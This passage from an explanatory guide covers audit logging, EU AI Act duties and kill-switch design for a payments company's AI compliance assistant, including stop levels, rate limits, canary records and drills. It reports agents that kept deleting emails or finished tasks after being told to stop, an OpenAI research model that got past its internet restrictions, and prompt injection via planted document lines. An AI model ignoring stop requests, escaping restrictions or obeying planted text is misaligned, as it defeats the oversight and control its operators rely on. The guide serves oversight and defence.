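The log also cannot show every human decision that relied on the false status. A manager may have seen "met" on a screen and renewed the contract. The compliance system's access records may show who opened the page, but the company will have to ask those people what they did next.

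### Confidential data and planted text in the log

A log that copied every document would put audit reports and customers' identity files in one place, where engineers without permission to see the originals might read them. An entry should instead hold the document's number and hash, and the document store should control who can open the document. The company then has to keep the document for as long as it keeps the entry, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash.

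Hashing does not conceal short pieces of personal data. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so someone could hash them all and see which one matches the hash of a customer's date of birth. Mixing a secret random value into each hash prevents this.

Investigations need a separate log. With few exceptions, US rules forbid a bank to disclose a suspicious activity report or anything that would reveal its existence. As Huyut notes, the EU's ban on tipping off is in Article 39 of its anti-money-laundering directive and moves to Article 73 of a new regulation on 10 July 2027. Even with its details hidden, an entry marked "restricted" beside a customer's name could reveal the investigation. The officer in charge should decide who can read this log, and a vendor's support staff should not have access by default.

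#### Keeping entries and deleting personal data

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, although people cannot demand the erasure of data that a company is legally required to keep. Deleting a log entry would break the hash chain. The company can avoid this by encrypting each customer's personal data with a separate key and computing the chain from the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, it destroys the key, so nobody can read the data but the chain can still be verified. The company should ask its data-protection lawyers whether this counts as deletion.

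#### When another AI reads the log

Log entries can contain untrusted text from search results, document passages and arguments that the server refused. If the company gives the log to a second AI model to summarise incidents, the hidden line could influence that model too. The model might leave SUP-0217 out of the summary or misuse any tools it has.

A model that reads the log should therefore have no tools, and its summary should link to the original entries so that people can check them. Ordinary database queries are safer when they are enough. Every log search in the SUP-0217 investigation was an exact match on a number or a hash, so none needed a language model.

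### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's main logging and oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and many compliance assistants probably don't qualify as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, credit assessment, life and health insurance, education and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Checking a supplier's backups, for example, is not in any of these areas.

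Anti-money-laundering tools would usually also fall outside the high-risk class under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that such a tool becomes high-risk if its provider also intends it to assess people's creditworthiness. A tool designed mainly to detect fraud is not classed as high-risk.

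An extra function can change the classification of the whole product. A KYC assistant that also produced credit scores would be high-risk. Dividing it among several agents would not change that because, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, the draft guidelines assess such arrangements from end to end. Using an AI system to rate the company's analysts from their log entries could also be high-risk, under the heading for monitoring and evaluating workers in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

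For systems that are high-risk, four articles matter most here:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page, which reproduces the text, includes a list of minimum fields, but only for remote biometric identification. A compliance team has to choose its own.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
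- **Article 19** requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it into service under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu.
- **Article 26** covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out their duties to assign oversight to competent people with enough authority, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

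The payments company built its own assistant, so it would be both provider and deployer if the assistant were high-risk. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law already requires.

The company should keep the log entries for a status change at least as long as anyone may rely on that status. It discovered the false "met" after 11 months, and entries kept for only the six-month minimum could have been deleted by then.

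An organisation also needs evidence that oversight takes place. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that an organisational chart does not prove this. It calls for a named reviewer, that person's authority, the event that triggers intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The company's approval entries contain much of this information, provided they include the rule that sent each call to a person.

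#### The dates after July 2026

An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Legal 500 advises companies not to expect a further delay, because the new dates do not depend on when technical standards are ready.

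If a high-risk system was already in service before the rules' start date for that system, they cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities have special rules. A company that later replaces the model or gives the assistant new tools should ask its lawyers whether that counts as a significant design change. The version history in the audit log would show what changed and when.

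#### Financial records and supervisory guidance

Some financial record-keeping rules apply however the AI Act classifies the tool. In the United States, SEC Rule 17a-4 sets out how securities brokers must preserve their business records, many of them for three or six years. Since the rule was amended in 2022, a broker that keeps records electronically can use either storage that prevents changes or a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every modification and deletion and let the broker recreate the original record. The rule does not cover the payments company, but its audit-trail requirement is a good test of any log of changes to compliance records.

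Supervisors have published less about AI agents. According to Huyut, US regulators excluded generative and agentic AI when they revised their model risk guidance in April 2026, and the UK's equivalent covers only the use of AI in models generally. Neither document therefore gives banks a list of fields to log for their assistants. Banks' existing duties on records, customer treatment and money laundering still apply when an assistant does the work.

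## Building and testing a kill switch

The audit log helps the payments company repair the damage from an attack it discovers later. If an analyst notices an attack in progress, the company must also be able to stop the assistant. A kill switch does this regardless of what the model outputs. The company should have one even if the EU AI Act's stop requirement does not cover its assistant.

A kill switch limits attacks that continue for a while, such as when the same hidden line arrives in dozens of suppliers' reports. It also lets the company withdraw an assistant that has started making mistakes after a bad update. It won't prevent a single false "met", because that takes only one call.

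### Why a message saying "stop" is not enough

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her emails and continued despite repeated messages telling it to stop. She had told it to ask before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost that instruction when its software condensed the context. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) reported that Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini", the computer hosting the agent.

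Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested how often agents obey such a request by telling them to halt after the first or second command of a routine server health check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 trials. In half of those trials, the request arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

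In a further test with six models, the agents stopped when asked in 28 of 120 trials (23%). When software outside the model ended the loop instead, the agents stopped in all 120 trials. This confirms that the software worked, since a model cannot continue without another turn.

Most of these models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may obey requests to stop more often. But the company needs a kill switch most when a model is already following someone else's instructions, which can include ignoring those requests.

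### The OpenAI run that did not stop automatically

A control outside the model can also fail. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI found a gap in its training environment's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped.

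OpenAI had announced in August that its monitoring tools would alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and that staff would pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). This rule is a good default because staff who are still unsure have to stop the run. But they need a working way to stop it, and they need to know they are expected to use it.

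In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has an identifier, and that the software running the models checks with Control Room whether the job may continue before producing any output. Once someone orders a stop, that software refuses the job's requests within 35 seconds. It doesn't do so immediately because it reuses recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI put the check in this software rather than in the jobs' own code because researchers change that code too often for it to hold a critical safeguard.

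The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that after a job is stopped, its own program may keep running without the model, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results or false-alarm figures.

In a compliance tool, an approved status change waiting in a queue can run without further output from the model, so the payments company should put its main stop in the server that passes every tool call to the executor. The company can also cut off the model to save money and prevent new proposals.

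### Five levels of stopping, and who may use them

If the only available stop shuts down every assistant, people will hesitate to use it. The company therefore needs smaller ones.

| Level | What stops | Example of a reason | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | A call that is waiting to run | An analyst requested the wrong document | The analyst or the approver |
| One tool | One tool, in every session | A faulty template puts the wrong text in evidence requests | Any team leader or the engineer on call |
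| One session | Every call from one review, including queued ones | A report contains a hidden line | Any analyst, or an automatic trigger |
| One assistant | All its sessions | Several reviews show changes nobody can explain | The duty manager, the engineer on call, or an automatic trigger |
| All assistants | Every AI assistant in the company | Someone has stolen a credential that several assistants use | The head of compliance, the head of security, or their deputies |

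One authorised person should be able to order any of these stops without consulting a colleague. Restarting should take two people, because a mistaken restart can do more damage than a short delay.

If a vendor hosts the assistant, the contract should specify who can stop it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's IT chief has that authority. The customer should be able to revoke the assistant's access to the customer's records without waiting for the vendor.

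#### The rule for algorithmic traders

Investment firms that let software place orders on stock exchanges have worked under a similar requirement for years. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, describes it as essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

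The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. It needs this information to stop one faulty algorithm without stopping everything. The payments company already has the equivalent, because its log records a session number for every call.

Under Article 2, compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill functionality or be able at all times to reach someone who does. At the payments company, this means the compliance team must still be able to stop its assistant when an engineer is on holiday.

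*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders on request when the member cannot do so for technical reasons. This gives the member a second control outside the firm. Similarly, the administrators of the payments company's database and mail server should be able to disable the assistant's accounts if the assistant's own server stops responding.

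The trading rule covers only unexecuted orders, so completed trades stand. A compliance kill switch has the same limit, so the company needs a separate procedure for changes already made.

### What happens during a stop

Suppose an analyst finds the hidden line while session S-881 is still running and orders a stop. The company should then take these steps in order:

1. The server blocks new calls by marking S-881 as stopped and refusing anything that carries its number.
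2. The server revokes the credentials the session uses to reach the document store, the database and other services.
3. It holds the session's queued calls and pending approvals. If an approver clicks "approve" on one of them, nothing happens. The server keeps the held calls because they may show what the attacker wanted.
4. An engineer finds out what happened to any call that had already started.
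5. The engineer copies the session's context, its queue and the files it read, before anyone restarts a server or deletes a document.
6. The duty manager tells the analyst in charge of the review and the people who rely on the affected records. If the supplier is under investigation, only the officer in charge should decide what anyone else hears.

Once someone gives the order, the first three steps should take seconds and need no further human decisions. If the company stops the whole assistant, it should hold the day's entire batch of evidence requests, so that delays to individual requests don't reveal an investigation.

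#### Tokens with time left

Software often gains access to a service by presenting a token, a digital pass that expires after a set time. Many services check only the token's signature and expiry time. If a token lasts 60 minutes and the company disables the account 10 minutes after issuing it, such a service will accept the token for another 50 minutes.

The server's block protects against this as long as every call passes through the server. It does not help if an attacker has copied the token, or if a developer has given the assistant another route to the service. The company can make tokens expire after five minutes, or have each service check with the issuer that a token is still valid. It should also close any open database connections, because they may stay open after the password changes.

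Each assistant needs its own credentials, since revoking a shared account would stop every assistant that used it. According to a workshop report from NIST, the US standards agency, isolating one machine may not contain an agent that reaches several services (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga criticizes US guidance from October 2026 because its list of things to monitor omits the identities and tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

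A service also has to check a credential at the moment it makes the change. In an experiment for *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) had agents fix software bugs and publish the results, and withdrew their approval to publish while they worked. A publishing service that checked only that the target had not changed accepted all twelve unauthorised publications by three leading models. A service that checked the approval in the same operation as the write accepted none.

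The payments company's executor should therefore check for a stop in the same database transaction that saves a new status. If it checks a second earlier, a stop ordered in between won't block the change. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, his general-purpose checking software took less than a millisecond longer on average than a check written directly into the service.

#### Calls that had already started

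An agent framework may report that it has cancelled a call when the call can still take effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks and found this problem in all of them, at least for some kinds of tool. Some also let an action finish after reporting that it had timed out. In the frameworks that could pause for approval, a second action in the same step could run during the pause, so a rejection came too late to prevent it.

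Khan's remedy was a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. The program blocked all the violations he had measured, but it cannot stop an action that bypasses it. The payments company's server and executor can do the same job if no tool can reach the database or the mail server without going through them.

If a status change had already started, the engineer can check the database to see whether it finished. Emails are harder to check. If the executor logged the attempt but no result, the email may or may not have been sent, so the engineer should look at the mail server's list of sent messages. Repeating the call to be safe could send a second email to a supplier who should not have received the first.

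### Failing closed

If the server cannot check whether a stop is in force, it should fail closed, meaning it refuses the call. If OpenAI's Control Room breaks down or comes under attack, the company's systems likewise refuse model requests until it recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI had applied this rule to its most advanced research first and planned to extend it to the rest within days.

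It is sometimes right for a tool to let operations through when it breaks. One of Munirathinam's tools could either warn agents away from a cluster of servers or block their changes. He designed it to fail this way because a fault could otherwise have blocked legitimate changes across the cluster. This was reasonable because he did not intend the tool as a security control.

Failing closed costs the payments company little. The assistant makes about 14 changes on a working day, and if an analyst needs 15 minutes to make each one without it, a full day's outage costs:

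14 × 15 minutes = 210 minutes, or 3.5 hours

Stopping an assistant does more harm when leaving its work undone has consequences. If a bank's assistant checks and releases payments, stopping it could delay people's wages. If an assistant sorts money-laundering alerts, stopping it might leave urgent ones unread. In both cases the assistant should still fail closed, but its work has to pass automatically to people, with the most urgent cases first. Analysts must also still be able to use the compliance system itself.

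### How many calls get through before the stop

The number of calls an attacker can make depends on how fast the assistant works and how long the company takes to notice and stop it. Suppose injected text makes the assistant produce 30 calls a minute. If someone notices after five minutes and needs another two to stop it, the total is:

30 × (5 + 2) = 210 calls

A rate limit is a cap on how many calls the server will run in a given time. If it allows two record changes a minute, the same seven minutes allow:

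2 × (5 + 2) = 14 record changes

That is about a normal day's total, which one analyst could recheck in an afternoon. The limit has to cover all sessions combined, because ten sessions at two changes a minute each could make 140 changes in seven minutes.

| Time to notice | Time to stop | Calls at 30 a minute | Record changes at 2 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 210 | 14 |
| 5 minutes | 35 seconds | about 168 | about 11 |
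| None (automatic trigger) | 2 minutes | 60 | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 hours, as in OpenAI's September run | 4,650 | 310 |

Noticing an attack sooner helps more here than stopping it faster, unless the stop fails. The last row also shows why a per-minute limit isn't enough, since two changes a minute would allow 960 in an eight-hour day. The company should add a daily limit of, say, 40 changes, which is nearly three times the normal number and applies even if nobody notices the attack.

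Article 8 of the trading regulation requires firms to set such limits on the price, value and number of orders before they deploy a trading algorithm.

### Automatic triggers

In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike began selling a kill switch that ends an agent, prevents it from starting again and cuts off its network access. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga objected that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time" (Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*). Mitiga has a commercial interest in detection, but the table above supports his point. The payments company can start with a few simple signals:

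| Signal | Threshold | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that fail the schema | Three in one session | Stop the session |
| A call that names another supplier's finding | One | Stop the session |
| Proposed record changes, all sessions together | More than 15 in an hour or 40 in a day | Stop the tools that change records |
| A refused call that names the planted test record | One | Stop the session and alert the duty manager |
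| A change to the planted test record | One | Stop the assistant |

The server should count proposed changes and not only completed ones, because the changes an attacker wants most will be waiting for approval.

The planted test record belongs to an invented supplier with one open finding. Nobody has a reason to open its review, so any call that names it is suspicious. If the server refuses the call, the model has probably been trying identifiers it was never given. If the call succeeds, the server's checks have failed, which justifies stopping the whole assistant. The company must leave the invented supplier out of its official reports so that it doesn't corrupt the compliance data.

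According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, US government guidance suggests a similar trap: "canaries" placed where an agent would find them only by leaving its permitted area. NIST and two security agencies published the guidance in October 2026 for organisations that train and test advanced AI agents.

The company should test its proposed rate thresholds against last year's log and count the false alarms before it turns them on. Legitimate work could exceed the threshold of 15 changes an hour, even though the assistant averages fewer than two. A report that resolves all five of SUP-0217's findings could lead to five status changes and five closures within minutes, and two such reviews in one hour would set off the alarm.

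None of these triggers would catch a single false "met", because it adds only one ordinary-looking change to the day's total. The company still depends on the approver and the auditor to prevent it.

### False alarms and deliberate triggering

Suppose a trigger wrongly fires on 1% of the 400 documents the company reviews each month. Stopping only the session would send four reviews a month to an analyst, while stopping the whole assistant would cause four outages a month, and someone would soon turn the trigger off. Check Point, another security company, warns that users work around safeguards that interrupt them too readily (ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*).

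When an agent has only overreached, Check Point prefers to steer it towards a safe way of finishing its task. In its own research tests, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did without safeguards. But Check Point recommends stopping an agent immediately and automatically if an outsider has taken control of it. For the payments company, a call that names another supplier's finding is close enough to a takeover to justify a stop.

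An attacker may also want the assistant to stop. A supplier facing a bad result could plant text that makes the model produce malformed calls, hoping to delay the review. With a session-level stop, an analyst then reads the supplier's report closely and may find what it is hiding. The analyst should keep the original review deadline so that the supplier gains no time.

The greater danger is that a document could stop everyone's work. In Munirathinam's experiment, the outside software ended the loop when it found a particular line of text in a tool's output. That works in a cooperative test, but at the payments company any supplier who learned the line could put it in a PDF and stop the work. The server should accept stop orders only from logged-in staff and its own counters.

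The hourly and daily limits need care for the same reason. If one session accounts for most of the proposed changes, the server should stop that session before stopping the tools for everyone. The company should keep the test record's identifier out of prompts and documents, and replace it if an outsider may have learned it.

### Restoring records and restarting

After a stop, the company can use the log to find each record the assistant changed and its earlier value. It should not restore all the old values. If the assistant changed a status from "not_met" to "met" and a colleague has since entered "partly_met" from a new audit, restoring "not_met" would erase correct work. The server can prepare a restoration wherever the record still holds the assistant's value, and send the other cases to an analyst. Each restoration needs its own log entry, and any that favours a supplier also needs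 approval.

People may have acted on the false records in the meantime. The analyst can trace those decisions through the log, as in the SUP-0217 investigation, and ask the people who made them to review them. If the assistant sent an email it should not have, someone has to decide whether a correction would help or only draw attention to the email.

Legal deadlines keep running while the assistant is off. In the United States, a bank generally has 30 days after detecting suspicious activity to file a report. Under the GDPR, a company that learns of a personal-data breach generally has 72 hours to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The compliance team therefore needs a list of due dates it can read without the assistant, and enough people who can still do the work by hand. Staff lose that skill if the assistant handles all the routine cases, so each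 analyst should complete a few without it every month.

The company should restart the assistant only when it has met these conditions:

- An engineer has found the cause and removed it. If D-5120 is still in the document store, the next review will read the hidden line again.
- The assistant has new credentials, and a test confirms that the old ones no longer work.
- The log, the triggers and the kill switch all work. The US guidance also asks for such checks before a restart.
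- The assistant has passed the company's injection tests, with the new attack added to them.
- An analyst has gone through the held calls. The server discards those from the affected sessions, and the assistant proposes the rest again from current records.
- Two people have approved the restart, at least one of them from outside the team that runs the assistant.

The guidance likewise tells organisations to resume only when their leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The guidance's definition of an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, but its checks are still useful because a broken log or an old password that still works is equally dangerous whatever caused the stop.

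The restart can happen in stages. OpenAI reviewed its paused research workloads one at a time, and some needed changes before they could resume. The payments company could allow only reading on the first day, then changes that do not favour a supplier, and finally the rest.

### A drill with measured times

A team that has never used its kill switch doesn't know how long a stop takes. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a "stand-down drill", which checks that a stopped agent is inactive and can no longer reach any system. It adds that agents that work together need to be tested together.

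Article 10 of the trading regulation provides a standard for stress-testing a kill switch. Firms must check each year that their systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand heavy traffic. The tests must use twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months and must not affect live trading.

The payments company can run its drill in a test system with invented records and several sessions at twice the busiest recent rate. One session reads a planted document and starts making harmful calls. The duty manager knows that a drill will take place that month, but not when. The results might look like this:

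| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The session makes its first harmful call |
| 10:03:20 | An alert reaches the duty manager |
| 10:05:00 | The manager orders a stop |
| 10:05:01 | The server refuses the session's next call |
| 10:05:30 | The document store rejects the session's token |
| 10:06:45 | A background program saves an approved change it had already taken from the queue |
| 10:07:00 | An engineer shuts down the background program |
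| 10:19:00 | The engineer has accounted for every call that had started |
| 10:40:00 | The manager has told everyone who relies on the affected records |

The server reacted to the stop order in one second, but a record changed 1 minute 45 seconds after the order. The company should therefore record a stopping time of two minutes, because only by then were further changes impossible. The delay came from a background program that saved the change without checking for a stop order. The team should fix the program and run the drill again.

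Once everything appears to have stopped, testers should try to get around the stop. They can use the old token, approve a held change, reopen the session, and ask a second assistant to finish the task. They should also turn off the service that records stops and confirm that the server then refuses calls. The drill should continue until the records are restored and the tool is restarted, and testers should time both steps.

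The company should repeat the drill every year and after any change to the server, the queues or the credentials. It should hold at least one drill at night or while the usual manager is on holiday, because a wrong telephone number on the contact list could then cause more delay than any of the software.
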